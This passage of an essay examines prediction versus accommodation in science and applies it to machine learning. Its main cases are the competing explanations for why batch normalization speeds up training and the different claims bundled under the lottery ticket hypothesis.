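Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, argue that the danger of accommodation is overfitting, where a theory fits the noise in its data and so does badly on new cases. In their example, Penny forms a theory from the first part of a dataset and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie forms hers from the whole dataset. Outsiders who know nothing else about the two theories have a reason to think that Penny did not overfit, because her predictions succeeded, but they have no such reason for Annie.

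When outsiders can inspect the theories, they may not need Penny's success. One way of scoring a model is the Akaike information criterion, which in the form Hitchcock and Sober use is

$$\log P(\text{data} \mid \text{best-fitting version of the model}) - k,$$

where $k$ is the number of adjustable parameters. A model with three extra parameters has to raise the first term by more than three to come out ahead. If both theories have scores like this, Hitchcock and Sober see no further reason to ask who predicted what.

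Douglas and Magnus accept the argument but doubt that it lets scientists do without prediction. The criterion depends on assumptions it cannot check, and it applies to curves and similar models. Nobody can count the adjustable parameters in an explanation written in words. They conclude that successful prediction gives several kinds of assurance, including that a theory's authors have not fiddled with it too much. They also conclude that working scientists never know enough to make prediction redundant.

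Counting parameters is an especially poor guide with neural networks, some of which fit noisy training data exactly and still do well on new data. *What is overfitting* (2021) connects this finding to the debate about accommodation and notes that it is puzzling only to someone who expects simpler models to generalize better. In practice, researchers judge a network on examples they held back from training, but they rarely set aside evidence to test their explanation of why it works.

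### How many stories did they try?

A correct prediction is also weak evidence when enough people are making predictions. Douglas and Magnus describe Eric Barnes's example of a community of coin-tossing experts, in which one who predicts correctly looks like a lottery winner. On average, one in 1,024 guessers will call ten tosses correctly. Failed explanations that a researcher tried and dropped likewise weaken the evidence for the one that fits, but readers usually don't hear about them.

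Suppose a true explanation of why a method works always fits the results, and a false one fits by luck one time in five. Suppose also that a researcher proposes one explanation before seeing the results, and that it has even odds of being true. If it fits, those odds rise to five to one, a probability of about 83%.

Now suppose that she tries ten stories and reports one that fits. If all ten are false, the chance that at least one of them fits anyway is

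$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89.$$

If one of the stories in her pool is true, a fit is certain. Finding a fit therefore multiplies the odds that the pool contains a true story by only 1/0.89, or about 1.1. If the chance that the pool held exactly one true story was 50% at the start, it is now about 53%.

The reported story is less likely to be true than the pool is to contain the true story, because false stories may also have fitted the result. If she picks at random among the stories that fitted, the one she reports has about a 24% chance of being true, up from the 5% that each of the ten began with. But a reader who mistakes the story for a prediction, and gives it even odds beforehand, will put its chance of being true at 83%.

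Passing one fresh test restores much of the lost confidence. She checks the story she reported, unchanged, against a new result that a false story would again fit only one time in five. If the story fits, its odds rise fivefold and its probability goes from 24% to about 61%. A second success brings it to about 89%. It makes no difference that she thought of the story after seeing the original result.

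This arithmetic assumes that the tests are independent, so a false story that passed the first test still has only a one-in-five chance of passing the next. If she merely retrains the same network on the same e-mails from new random weights, the quirk of those e-mails that made a false story fit may well make it fit again. If a false story has a 90% chance of passing again, a pass raises the odds by a factor of only 1.1. The 89% figure for the pool likewise assumes that the ten stories pass or fail independently. Ten wordings of one story would all pass or all fail, and a pass would raise the odds by the full factor of five.

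In machine learning the pool can grow quickly. The programmer could define copying as correlation between activations, as similarity between weights, or as the number of units she can delete without harm. She could measure it at four stages of training and in five network designs, which makes 60 versions of her theory. If every version is false but each has a one in 20 chance of fitting anyway, and the versions are independent, the chance that at least one fits is about 95%. Real versions overlap, so the true figure is lower, but she could try them all in an afternoon without thinking of it as a search.

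The same quick experiments also make new tests easy. She can choose one version, write it down, and train new networks on e-mail from a different company by the next morning. An astronomer whose theory explained Mercury's orbit had to wait for an eclipse to test what it predicted about the bending of starlight. Leaving a new test out of a paper is harder to excuse when the test is so quick to run.

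### Hypothesizing after the results are known

In 1998 the psychologist Norbert Kerr named the practice of presenting an accommodation as a prediction HARKing, for "hypothesizing after the results are known". Douglas and Magnus imagine a scientist who secretly collects evidence, adjusts her theory to match it, and announces that her theory predicts such evidence. She deceives readers about when she had the idea and, more harmfully, about how many ideas she discarded. The second deception leads readers to credit her with a factor of five when she deserves much less.

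Even honest researchers can have this problem. Choi retells an example from the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken, in which a researcher expects Democrats to do better on a mathematics problem about healthcare and Republicans on one about the military. If the effect appears only among men, she can reason that men are more ideological, and if it appears only among women, that women respond more to context. She may run a single analysis and sincerely believe that theory led her to it. Worrall's account requires us to tell whether a theory needed the data, and Choi uses the example to show how hard that can be. The answer may be obvious in a mature science, but it often isn't in a field where a plausible theoretical reason is always available. In this respect, machine learning resembles social science more than celestial mechanics.

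Psychologists responded to HARKing and similar practices with preregistration, in which researchers deposit their hypothesis and analysis plan in a public archive before they collect data. In a stricter form, the Registered Report, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the results.

In principle, preregistration shows readers a research group's failures along with its successes, and so how reliable the group's ideas are. The odds calculation and Maher's account both need this information. Preregistration also exposes selective reporting. Choi describes a paper that reports 20 neatly alternating coin tosses, which look much less impressive once readers learn that the plan called for 35.

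The evidence that preregistration works in practice is mixed. Researchers often depart from their plans, and by one estimate almost half of the preregistered studies in a large archive remained unpublished. A 2023 study claimed that rigorous practices, including preregistration, had produced highly replicable findings. Critics pointed out that it had no control condition and that its authors had apparently not preregistered this central claim, and the journal eventually retracted it. Some critics of preregistration say that it distracts from the worse problem of theories that are too vague to test.

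Registered Reports have better support. Two studies found that they yield positive results less often than ordinary papers do. Anne Scheel and colleagues calculated how large the gap they found could be if the format had no effect on flexible analysis or selective publication. To match it, more than 90% of the hypotheses in ordinary papers would have to be true and the studies would need a better than 90% chance of detecting a true effect, and neither is plausible.

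Preregistration works less well in machine learning than in psychology. A machine learning researcher can train a small network overnight, see the result, and register it as a prediction in the morning, while a psychologist who needs 500 volunteers cannot easily run the study in secret first. A better safeguard is for someone else to run the test, preferably on a model or dataset that did not exist when the theory appeared. New models come out often enough that one is usually available.

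### What lateness shows

When a theory comes after the result it explains, its authors had the chance to shape it to fit. Readers who don't know how the theory was developed have some reason for caution, because they can't tell how many other theories would have explained the result equally well. The timing doesn't show that the authors did so, let alone that the theory is false. Once readers can see that the theory had no adjustable parts, or that it has passed an independent test, its timing is no longer a reason for caution.

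Coming after the result can even be an advantage for a theory. Dellsén points out that people who build a theory around existing data have little reason to tamper with the data, while people with a prediction at stake have a strong one. Choi replies that preregistration protects predictions in much the same way. But Dellsén's point fits gated layers well, because Shazeer published the improvement with no theory to defend. Nobody needs to suspect that he chose his measurements to favor the condition number explanation, which Lyu and colleagues offered six years later.

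Those six years don't count against the explanation. It would be more useful to know how many other mathematical quantities would also have favored gating if Lyu and colleagues had examined them. If gating speeds up training because it changes the condition number, it should not speed up training in networks where it leaves that number unchanged. A researcher who can find or build such networks could state this prediction before training them.

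## Why batch normalization speeds up training: three explanations tested

Researchers have run tests of this kind on batch normalization, which Rahimi used as an example in his talk on alchemy. Its inventors explained its success in 2015. A group at MIT rejected their explanation in 2018 and offered another. In 2020, two researchers at DeepMind proposed a third and tested it by replacing batch normalization with something simpler.

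### What the method does

Training usually takes each gradient step on a batch, a small group of examples, instead of on one example or on all of them. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, proposed using the batch to rescale the values inside the network. If a unit computes the numbers $x_1, \dots, x_m$ for the $m$ examples in a batch, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, batch normalization replaces each of them with

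$$y_i = \gamma \, \frac{x_i - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta.$$

The constant $\epsilon$ is tiny and only prevents division by zero. The network learns $\gamma$ and $\beta$ along with its weights, so it can restore the original scale and average if that lowers the loss.

Suppose a unit in the spam network computes 1, 7, 7 and 9 for a batch of four messages. The mean is 6 and the deviations from it are −5, 1, 1 and 3, so the variance is (25 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 9 and the standard deviation is 3. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the unit passes on about −1.67, 0.33, 0.33 and 1. If its weights were ten times larger, it would compute 10, 70, 70 and 90 and pass on the same four numbers. But if the last message were replaced by one for which the unit computes 1, the mean would fall to 4 and both 7s would become 1 instead of 0.33. During training, the network's response to a message therefore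 depends on which other messages are in its batch. After training, the network uses fixed averages instead, so its response no longer depends on the other messages.

In Ioffe and Szegedy's test on an ImageNet classifier, batch normalization reduced the training steps needed to reach 72.2% accuracy from 31 million to 13.3 million. When they also raised the learning rate fivefold and made several smaller changes, such as removing dropout, the network needed only 2.1 million. The original network could not train at that learning rate because its weights grew beyond the largest number the computer could store.

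### Internal covariate shift

Ioffe and Szegedy argued that batch normalization speeds up training by reducing what they called internal covariate shift. Every layer after the first takes its inputs from earlier layers, whose weights change at each training step, so the distribution of those inputs changes too. Suppose the final unit of the spam network has learned that an activation above 5 usually means spam. If the first layer changes so that ordinary messages produce a 6, the final unit has to learn a new threshold. Batch normalization fixes the mean and variance of the values before $\gamma$ and $\beta$ rescale them. In Ioffe and Szegedy's account, later layers then learn faster because they have less readjusting to do.

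Their direct evidence came from a small network that reads handwritten digits. With batch normalization, the distribution of inputs to one typical unit in the last layer before the output stayed much steadier, and test accuracy rose faster. This supports the claim that the steadying effect was present in one unit of one network, but the steadier inputs and the faster learning could be separate effects of the same change. They also added batch normalization to a deep network with sigmoid units, an older kind of unit that is hard to train, and its accuracy rose from chance to 69.8%. They wrote that they had "verified" that reducing the shift makes it possible to train such networks. The result confirms that the method helps, but it doesn't show that reducing the shift is the reason.

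Ioffe and Szegedy say they designed batch normalization to reduce internal covariate shift, so their theory was not post hoc in the usual sense, and it correctly predicted that the method would work. But the prediction was not very risky. Researchers had known since the 1990s that networks train faster when their inputs have a mean of zero and a variance of one. Someone who had never thought about covariate shift could have expected the same of the inputs to inner layers.

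Lipton and Steinhardt complain that the theory was too vague for anyone to judge whether it was true. Ioffe and Szegedy said that their method reduces changes in a distribution but never said how they measure the change. Lipton and Steinhardt also object to the name. In statistics, covariate shift means that the inputs change while the correct answer for each input stays the same, which is narrower than what Ioffe and Szegedy described. Later papers still repeated the claim as fact. *Normalization Propagation* (2016) credits Ioffe and Szegedy with identifying an important problem and offers a new way to solve it. Lipton and Steinhardt quote another paper that calls it "well-known" that the shift makes deep networks hard to train.

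### Putting the shift back in

In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) ran the missing test of whether batch normalization stabilizes the distribution of a layer's inputs. They trained a VGG network, a standard design for image recognition, with and without batch normalization on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The network with batch normalization trained much faster and reached 83% test accuracy, compared with 80% for the other. But when they plotted the distribution of a layer's inputs during training, its stability hardly differed between the two networks.

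Santurkar and colleagues then kept the batch normalization and destabilized its outputs. After each normalization layer, they multiplied every activation by a random factor, roughly between 1 and 1.25, and added a random amount, roughly between −0.5 and 0.5. They changed the distribution of this noise at every step, so each layer's inputs kept shifting. If batch normalization helped by keeping those inputs stable, the noise should have undone the benefit. But the noisy network trained almost as well as the normalized one and much better than the ordinary one, although its activations were *less* stable than the ordinary network's. When they added the same amount of noise to the ordinary network, it failed to train at all, so the noise was strong enough to disrupt training.

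This refutes the claim that batch normalization speeds up this network by stabilizing the distributions of its layers' inputs. The control is still good evidence that unstable inputs can harm a network. A defender of the original theory might add that each normalization layer protects the network from a harmful shift by removing much of the noise that entered after the previous one. That may be right, but it is a new theory, in which batch normalization helps a network tolerate the shift rather than making the shift smaller.

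Santurkar and colleagues also tried normalizations that divide by other measures of size, such as those based on the absolute values or the largest value. These do not hold the variance fixed, and they made the input distributions shift more than in a network with no normalization. Networks using them still trained about as well as networks using batch normalization. In a 25-layer network with no nonlinear units, the normalization based on absolute values worked better than batch normalization.

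Someone could still reply that the mean and variance are the wrong things to measure. Santurkar and colleagues therefore proposed a second definition, based on gradients. At a given training step, they calculated a layer's gradient with all the weights as they stood, $G$, and again after updating the layers before it, $G'$. The shift is the length of the difference,

$$\lVert G - G' \rVert.$$

This measure is zero if updating the earlier layers leaves the layer's own task unchanged. By this measure, normalized networks often had *more* shift than ordinary ones. The difference was greatest in the 25-layer linear network. The ordinary version had almost no shift. In the normalized version, the two gradients were almost uncorrelated, yet it trained far better.

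The new definition is only partly fair to Ioffe and Szegedy, who defined the shift as a change in the distribution of activations. A distribution can stay the same while the gradient changes. In the batch of four messages, the first and last could swap values, so that the message with a 1 now had a 9. The mean and variance would stay the same, but the next layer would have to learn something different. So the gradient experiment alone does not test the shift as they defined it. But Ioffe and Szegedy cared about the distribution because they thought later layers had to keep readjusting, and the gradient difference measures that readjustment more directly than the mean and variance do. They also did not specify a measure, so any critic had to supply one.

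Together, the two experiments make Ioffe and Szegedy's theory very hard to defend. Batch normalization works without reducing the shift when that means unstable distributions, and it often increases the shift when that means changing gradients. Somebody could propose a third measure, but after two failures it would be convincing only if they stated it before seeing the results. The possibility claim still holds, since a method could help a network by steadying its inputs. The presence claim is doubtful even for VGG, where the distributions hardly differed, and the causal claim is false there. Ioffe and Szegedy had meant the causal claim to hold for deep networks in general, and Santurkar and colleagues got similar preliminary results with other designs.

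### A smoother loss landscape

Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that batch normalization smooths the loss landscape, which is the loss as a function of the network's weights. The gradient gives the slope of the landscape only at the current weights. If the slope changes abruptly nearby, a long step may increase the loss, but if it changes slowly, long steps are safe and the learning rate can be higher. To measure smoothness, they moved various distances along the gradient at each stage of training and recorded how much the loss and the gradient varied. Early in training, the gradient varied almost 100 times less in the VGG network with batch normalization than in the one without it.

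They also proved several theorems. Theorem 4.1 compares two networks with the same weights, one of which has a single batch normalization layer added. For one unit and a batch of $m$ examples, let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the unit's $m$ values in the ordinary network, and $\hat{g}$ the same gradient in the normalized network. With $\hat{x}_i$ for the normalized values before $\gamma$ and $\beta$ apply, the theorem is

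$$\lVert \hat{g} \rVert^2 \le \frac{\gamma^2}{\sigma^2} \left( \lVert g \rVert^2 - \frac{1}{m} \Big( \sum_i g_i \Big)^2 - \frac{1}{m} \Big( \sum_i g_i \hat{x}_i \Big)^2 \right).$$

Batch normalization cancels any change that raises all the values in a batch equally or stretches them all away from their mean by the same factor. The loss therefore has no slope in those directions, and the two subtracted terms remove their contribution. Suppose $g$ is (1, 1, 1, 1) for the batch of four messages, which means the ordinary network could change its loss by raising all four values together. The bracket is then 4 − 16/4 − 0 = 0, so the slope in the normalized network is zero.

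The theorem holds for any weights and any loss function, but it covers only one added layer at one moment in training and treats $\gamma$ and $\beta$ as constants. The proof also assumes that the gradient from the later layers is the same in both networks. This is true if $\gamma$ and $\beta$ restore the original values, in which case the factor $\gamma^2/\sigma^2$ is 1. Otherwise the later layers receive different values, and the gradients may differ. If $\gamma$ is larger than $\sigma$, the bound can exceed the ordinary network's slope. The theorem also bounds the slope with respect to a unit's values, but training changes weights. For weights, Santurkar and colleagues proved only a worst-case version.

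The theorem is good support for the claim that batch normalization *can* flatten a landscape, but it doesn't establish that training goes faster for that reason. Santurkar and colleagues tested the old theory by changing its proposed cause while leaving the rest of the method alone. They never did the same with smoothness. Their alternative normalizations all smoothed the landscape and improved training, as expected under their theory, but this would also happen if smoothness and speed were separate effects of normalizing.

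### The edge of stability

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found a problem with the smoothness measurements. It starts from a limit on how much curvature gradient descent can tolerate. Take a single weight $w$ with the loss $\frac{1}{2} a w^2$, a parabola whose curvature is $a$. The gradient is $aw$, so one step gives

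$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta a w_t = (1 - \eta a)\, w_t.$$

The weight approaches the minimum at zero only if $1 - \eta a$ lies between −1 and 1, which for positive curvature means that $a$ must be less than $2/\eta$. With a learning rate of 0.1 the limit is 20. If the curvature is 19, each step multiplies the weight by −0.9, so it jumps from one side of the minimum to the other but closes in. If the curvature is 21, each step multiplies it by −1.1 and the jumps grow without end. With many weights, what matters is the sharpness, the curvature in the direction where the landscape bends most. (Formally, it is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives.)

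The conventional advice is to choose a learning rate small enough to keep the sharpness under this limit. Cohen and colleagues trained many networks with full-batch gradient descent, which uses every training example at every step, and found that the sharpness does not stay under the limit at any reasonable learning rate. It tended to rise to $2/\eta$ and then hover there or just above. The loss went up and down from step to step but kept falling over longer periods. They called this regime the edge of stability, and left it to later theory to explain why training does not break down there. One of their networks, a VGG with batch normalization, trained in 329 steps at a learning rate of 0.16. With tiny steps, its sharpness climbed from about 6 to more than 2,200, so staying under the limit would have taken more than 16,000 steps.

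Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 tends to bring the sharpness to about 20 with or without batch normalization, so measuring sharpness during training may not reveal whether batch normalization makes the loss smoother. In the same way, you can't compare the insulation of two houses by measuring their indoor temperatures if both thermostats are set to 20 degrees.

To test the smoothness explanation, Cohen and colleagues trained two small image networks, one with batch normalization and one without, at the same set of learning rates. They used Santurkar and colleagues' measure of how fast the gradient changes along the direction of a step, but took it only over the distance the step covers. In both networks it started near zero, jumped to $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and stayed there. Batch normalization gave no advantage in smoothness, but the normalized network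 still trained faster at every learning rate. Cohen and colleagues also noticed that in the original plot for VGG, trained at a learning rate of 0.1, the measure hovers around 20, or $2/\eta$, for both networks, and the only difference is that it behaves more regularly for the normalized one.

The original plot for the 25-layer linear network did show a large advantage, but Santurkar and colleagues had measured it over distances up to 30 times the length of a training step. Cohen and colleagues repeated the measurement from four random starting points. They found the same advantage over the longer distance, but it disappeared over the length of one step. Whether a step lowers the loss depends only on the loss at the point it reaches, so the shape of the landscape beyond that point has no effect.

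These results are for full-batch gradient descent, which practitioners almost never use. With small batches, the sharpness does not always settle, and nobody can calculate its level from the learning rate alone, so a difference in smoothness could still matter. Cohen and colleagues also could not explain why, at very small learning rates, the sharpness of normalized networks stopped a little short of the limit and reached it only at points between one step and the next.

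Whether a normalized network has a smoother landscape therefore depends on the distance over which smoothness is measured. Over long distances it can be smoother, and Cohen and colleagues say this may be why it tolerates higher learning rates. But they found that it was no smoother over the distance covered by one step of full-batch training, so smoothness at that scale cannot be why the normalized network trained faster at the same learning rate. The MIT paper's best experiment tested the old theory, and its success made the new one look better supported than it was.

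### The size of the signal in residual networks

In *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks*, De and Smith (2020) asked why batch normalization, besides speeding up training, makes it possible to train much deeper networks, provided they are residual networks. A residual network consists of blocks that each add the result of their computation to their input instead of replacing the input. The skip connection carries the input forward unchanged, and the residual branch computes the result that is added to it.

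De and Smith calculated the variance of the values in such a network before training begins. Without normalization, the residual branch's output has about the same variance as its input, so adding the two doubles the variance. Ten blocks multiply it by $2^{10}$, or 1,024. With normalization, the branch first rescales its input to a variance of 1, so each block adds only about 1 to the total. By the hundredth block, the skip connection's values have a variance of about 100, and the branch contributes about 1% of the output's variance. Each deep block therefore passes its input on almost unchanged. Gradients also pass back along the same paths nearly intact, so the network can start to learn.

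If this is why deep residual networks can be trained, then shrinking the branches by some other means should work too. De and Smith removed the normalization and multiplied each branch by a single learnable number, $\alpha$, starting at zero or at $1/\sqrt{d}$ for a network of $d$ blocks. They called this SkipInit. For comparison, they also started $\alpha$ at 1, which leaves the branches at full size. In another version they divided each block's output by $\sqrt{2}$, which stops the values from exploding but lets the branch go on supplying half of every output. They trained each version on CIFAR-10, with these test accuracies:

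| Layers | Batch normalization | SkipInit, α = 0 | SkipInit, α = 1/√d | SkipInit, α = 1 | Output divided by √2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 93.5% | 93.3% | 93.0% | 93.0% | 92.4% |
| 100 | 94.7% | 94.2% | 94.2% | failed | 88.9% |
| 1,000 | 94.6% | 94.3% | 94.2% | failed | failed |

They also ran the reverse experiment, keeping batch normalization but placing it on the skip connection, where it no longer shrinks the branch relative to the skip path. Very deep networks then failed to train. In both experiments, the benefit depended on shrinking the branch, not on whether the network used batch normalization. Neither of the other two explanations has passed a test like this.

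De and Smith then tested whether batch normalization helps mainly by allowing a higher learning rate. It did raise the highest rate at which training was stable. But with small batches, the best learning rate was far below that limit and about the same with or without normalization, and the normalized network was still more accurate. The higher limit helped only with large batches. On ImageNet with 256 images per batch, SkipInit reached 74.9% accuracy and batch normalization 75.0%, but with 4,096 images per batch, SkipInit fell to 70.8% while batch normalization stayed at 74.9%. Large batches matter commercially because many chips can process one in parallel.

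The causal claim is well supported here. It explains why very deep residual networks can be trained at all, but not the results on VGG or the 2015 results, because neither VGG nor Ioffe and Szegedy's classifier had skip connections. Santurkar and colleagues avoided residual networks because skip connections seemed to provide some of the same benefits as batch normalization, which would have confused the comparison. Batch normalization may work for different reasons in different networks.

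### Rebuilding the benefits without the method

SkipInit's failure with large batches showed that the size of the signal was only part of the story even in residual networks. Brock, De and colleagues (2021), in *High-Performance Large-Scale Image Recognition Without Normalization*, listed four benefits that earlier research had attributed to batch normalization, and combined a substitute for each:

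- To keep the residual branches small, they multiplied them by fixed numbers, calculated in advance from how fast the signal should grow.
- Because ReLU never outputs a negative number, the activations for unrelated images grow more and more alike with depth, until an untrained network may give every image the same label. Batch normalization prevents this by subtracting the mean. Brock and colleagues standardized each unit's incoming *weights* instead.
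- The random makeup of each batch adds noise, which tends to reduce overfitting. Dropout and a similar method took over this role.
- For stable training with large batches, they limited each unit's gradient to a small fraction of the size of its weights, a technique they called adaptive gradient clipping.

An earlier version without the clipping matched batch-normalized networks at 1,024 images per batch but fell behind at 4,096. With the clipping, it equaled or beat them at batch sizes up to 4,096, in networks of both 50 and 200 layers. Brock and colleagues then designed a new family of networks on these principles. The best reached 86.5% accuracy on ImageNet, a record at the time for models trained without extra data. A smaller one matched a leading batch-normalized network while training up to 8.7 times faster.

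The comparison at equal depth is more informative, because the record-setting networks also had a new architecture, which could account for some of their advantage. The equal-depth result is good evidence that the list of benefits leaves out nothing large, since otherwise the substitutes should have fallen short, as SkipInit did. But a substitute can do the same job in a different way. Gradient clipping makes large batches workable by shrinking oversized steps, and its success does not show how batch normalization does so. Of the four substitutes, the one for branch size comes closest to reproducing what batch normalization does, and De and Smith had already tested that part separately.

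### Transformers without normalization

Transformers never depended on batch statistics. They normally use layer normalization, which computes the mean and standard deviation of the numbers for a single token, so other examples have no influence. Dynamic Tanh, introduced in 2025, removes even these statistics. It puts each number separately through an S-shaped curve that scales small values almost proportionally and squashes extreme ones. Later that year, in *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) searched for a better curve and chose one they call Derf, based on the error function from statistics. In an image classifier tested on ImageNet, Derf scored 82.8%, compared with 82.5% for Dynamic Tanh and 82.3% for layer normalization. It also did better in image generation and in modeling DNA.

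Training a competitive transformer therefore doesn't require batch statistics or any other measured mean and variance. This is weaker evidence about why batch normalization helps the networks that use it, because Derf replaced layer normalization. Derf's advantage also seems to come from something other than faster training. Models with Derf had higher training loss than models with layer normalization but did better on new data.

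Seven years after the noise experiment, Chen and colleagues still wrote that keeping a curve's outputs centered on zero "could reduce internal covariate shifts". They tested centering by moving the curve up, down or sideways. Large enough moves lowered accuracy, and a move of 2 made training fail, so centering clearly matters. But each move stayed the same throughout training, so the experiment does not test whether *changing* distributions are harmful.

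The idea that signal size matters has fared better in transformers. De and Smith had expected their argument to extend to those that normalize on the residual branch, and Alekseev (2026), in *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers*, made a similar calculation for them. The variance of the signal again grows in proportion to depth. Layer normalization divides by the size of the signal, so each deeper block amplifies the gradient less, by a factor of roughly $1 + c/\ell$ at depth $\ell$, where $c$ is a constant. With an S-shaped curve the factor shrinks more slowly, roughly as $1 + c/\sqrt{\ell}$. If $c$ were 0.5, a hundred such factors would multiply to about 11 in the first case and about 6,000 in the second. (The quantity they multiply is the average squared size of the gradient.)

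This would explain why transformers without normalization need more careful tuning. The calculation assumes very wide layers, simplified inputs and attention that weights all positions equally, but it agreed with measurements on real images. In a transformer of 128 blocks, the predicted amplification in the middle and deep blocks was typically within a factor of 1.25 of the measured value. The theory also implies that a curve with a gentler slope at the start of training amplifies gradients less. When Alekseev trained image transformers with Derf, the ones whose curves started with a gentler slope remained stable over a wider range of learning rates and depths.

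## The lottery ticket hypothesis: what was shown, what was conjectured and what was proved

Shrinking a residual branch changes the overall size of a network's signals but leaves the individual starting weights to chance. The lottery ticket hypothesis gives those weights a much larger role. Researchers use the name for an experimental result about small networks, a conjecture about why large networks train well, and a theorem about untrained networks. Only the conjecture would explain the success of large networks, and it has the least evidence.

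### Pruning a network and training it again

Engineers can often prune, or delete, more than 90% of a trained network's weights without making it less accurate. The pruned network takes less computation to run. Training the small network from the start would save even more computation, but pruned networks that start from new random weights usually learn slowly and end up less accurate.

Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found that some pruned networks train well if they start from their *old* random weights. The procedure has four steps:

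1. Draw random starting weights and keep a copy.
2. Train the full network.
3. Delete the weights that ended up closest to zero.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their starting values and train again without the others.

Suppose training changes the six weights of the spam network from 0.5, −0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2 to 0.9, −0.1, 0.3, 0.8, 1.1 and 0.7. Deleting the two closest to zero removes −0.1 and 0.3, so the first unit receives only the number of links and the second only the number of words in capitals. The four remaining weights return to their starting values of 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2, and training begins again. Frankle and Carbin usually repeated this cycle, deleting about 20% of the remaining weights each time, so that about half of the original weights were left after three rounds and about a fifth after seven.

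To state the hypothesis formally, let $\theta_0$ be the starting weights and let $m$ be a mask, a list with a 1 for each weight that stays and a 0 for each one that goes. The pruned network starts from $m \odot \theta_0$, where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. Suppose the full network reaches its lowest loss on held-back examples at step $j$, with test accuracy $a$, and the pruned network does so at step $j'$, with accuracy $a'$. The hypothesis is that some mask exists for which

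$$j' \le j, \qquad a' \ge a, \qquad \lVert m \rVert_0 \ll |\theta|,$$

where $\lVert m \rVert_0$ is the number of weights that stay and $|\theta|$ the number in the full network. Frankle and Carbin call such a subnetwork a winning ticket.

The main example was Lenet, a network with 266,000 weights that classifies handwritten digits. With 21.1% of its weights left, it reached its lowest loss on held-back data 38% sooner than the full network. Accuracy was highest with 13.5% of the weights left, more than 0.3 percentage points above the full network's, and fell back to the full network's level with 3.6% left.

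As a control, Frankle and Carbin kept each ticket's connections but drew new starting weights. Accuracy then fell below the full network's when 21.1% of the weights were left, while the original tickets' accuracy did not fall below it until 2.9% were left. At 21%, the original ticket learned 2.5 times as fast as the version with new weights and was half a percentage point more accurate. The connections alone therefore cannot explain the tickets' success on Lenet. In two of three small image networks, though, moderate pruning helped a little even with new weights.

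Frankle and Carbin found each mask by training from the original weights, so the mask suited those weights. The control used the same mask with new weights. It therefore does not show that the original weights were better than the new ones before anyone chose a mask.

### The conjecture about large networks

Frankle and Carbin also tried to explain why large networks are easier to train than the small ones that pruning produces. Their "untested conjecture" was that gradient descent finds and trains a subset of well-initialized weights. A larger network contains more subnetworks, so it is more likely to contain one that is well initialized.

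The LeNet experiments fit this conjecture, but they would also fit if every weight had contributed to the first round of training and most had become dispensable only at the end. In that case, the mask would give the smaller network information that took the full network to find.

Testing the conjecture requires a way to tell which weights are well initialized without looking at how training turned out. If "well initialized" only means that training made use of the weight, the conjecture is true by definition. Replacing the ticket's starting weights inside the full network would not be enough of a test, because if the network still trained well, a defender could reply that it contained another ticket.

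### A theorem about untrained networks

Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020), in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, proved something that sounds even stronger. Take any target network $F$ with ReLU units and weights within certain bounds. A random network that is twice as deep and wide enough will, with high probability, contain a subnetwork $\tilde{G}$ that nearly reproduces the target's output *without any training*:

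$$\sup_{\lVert x \rVert \le 1} \big| \tilde{G}(x) - F(x) \big| \le \epsilon.$$

The inequality holds for every input $x$ of length at most 1, and $\epsilon$ can be made arbitrarily small by using a wider random network.

A later version of the proof, by Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SUBSETSUM*, makes it easy to see why this is true. Suppose the target contains a weight of 0.40, and the random network offers these ten numbers in its place:

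0.62, −0.35, 0.91, −0.78, 0.14, −0.53, 0.27, 0.48, −0.09, −0.86

The closest single number to 0.40 is 0.48, but 0.91 + 0.27 − 0.78 is exactly 0.40. This is not very surprising, because we can keep or drop each number, which gives $2^{10}$ = 1,024 subsets. Their sums all lie between −2.61 and 2.42, so neighboring sums are about 0.005 apart on average. Ten more numbers would raise the number of subsets to over a million.

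In a simplified network without ReLU, ten units multiply the same input by these ten numbers, and a final unit adds up the results. Deleting seven of the ten units leaves a network that multiplies its input by 0.40. Pensia and colleagues extended this construction to ReLU units and repeated it for every weight in the target network. Because each extra number doubles the number of subsets, the random network need not be much wider than the target. Ignoring constants and minor factors, for a two-layer target 100 units wide and an error of 0.01, the formula in the first proof gives a width of about $4 \times 10^{14}$, and the formula in the later proof gives about 1,000.

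None of this involves data, a loss or a gradient. Gradient descent would solve the same problem differently. The ten numbers add up to −0.19, which is 0.59 below the target of 0.40. In this simple network, the loss changes at the same rate with respect to each number, so gradient descent raises each by 0.059 and stops when the total reaches the target. It deletes nothing and treats 0.91, 0.27 and −0.78 the same as the rest. The good subnetwork was there from the start, as the theorem guarantees, but it played no part in the success of training.

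The ten numbers can also produce the opposite of the right answer, since 0.48 − 0.35 − 0.53 = −0.40. Pensia and colleagues' theorem covers all targets of a given size, so a random network large enough to contain a good spam filter also contains one that gets every message wrong. So the existence of a good subnetwork is no reason to expect that training will find it. Malach and colleagues showed that, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard for computers, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find the best subnetwork.

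The theorem supports only a claim about what is possible. The paper's title also overstates the result, because Frankle and Carbin compared a subnetwork with the full network it came from, while the theorem compares it with a target network smaller than the full one. Good untrained subnetworks do occur in real networks. Pensia and colleagues cite an experiment in which Ramanujan and colleagues pruned a random 50-layer network until it was as accurate as a trained 34-layer one. But they found that subnetwork by searching for good masks, which ordinary training does not do.

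### Larger networks and rewinding

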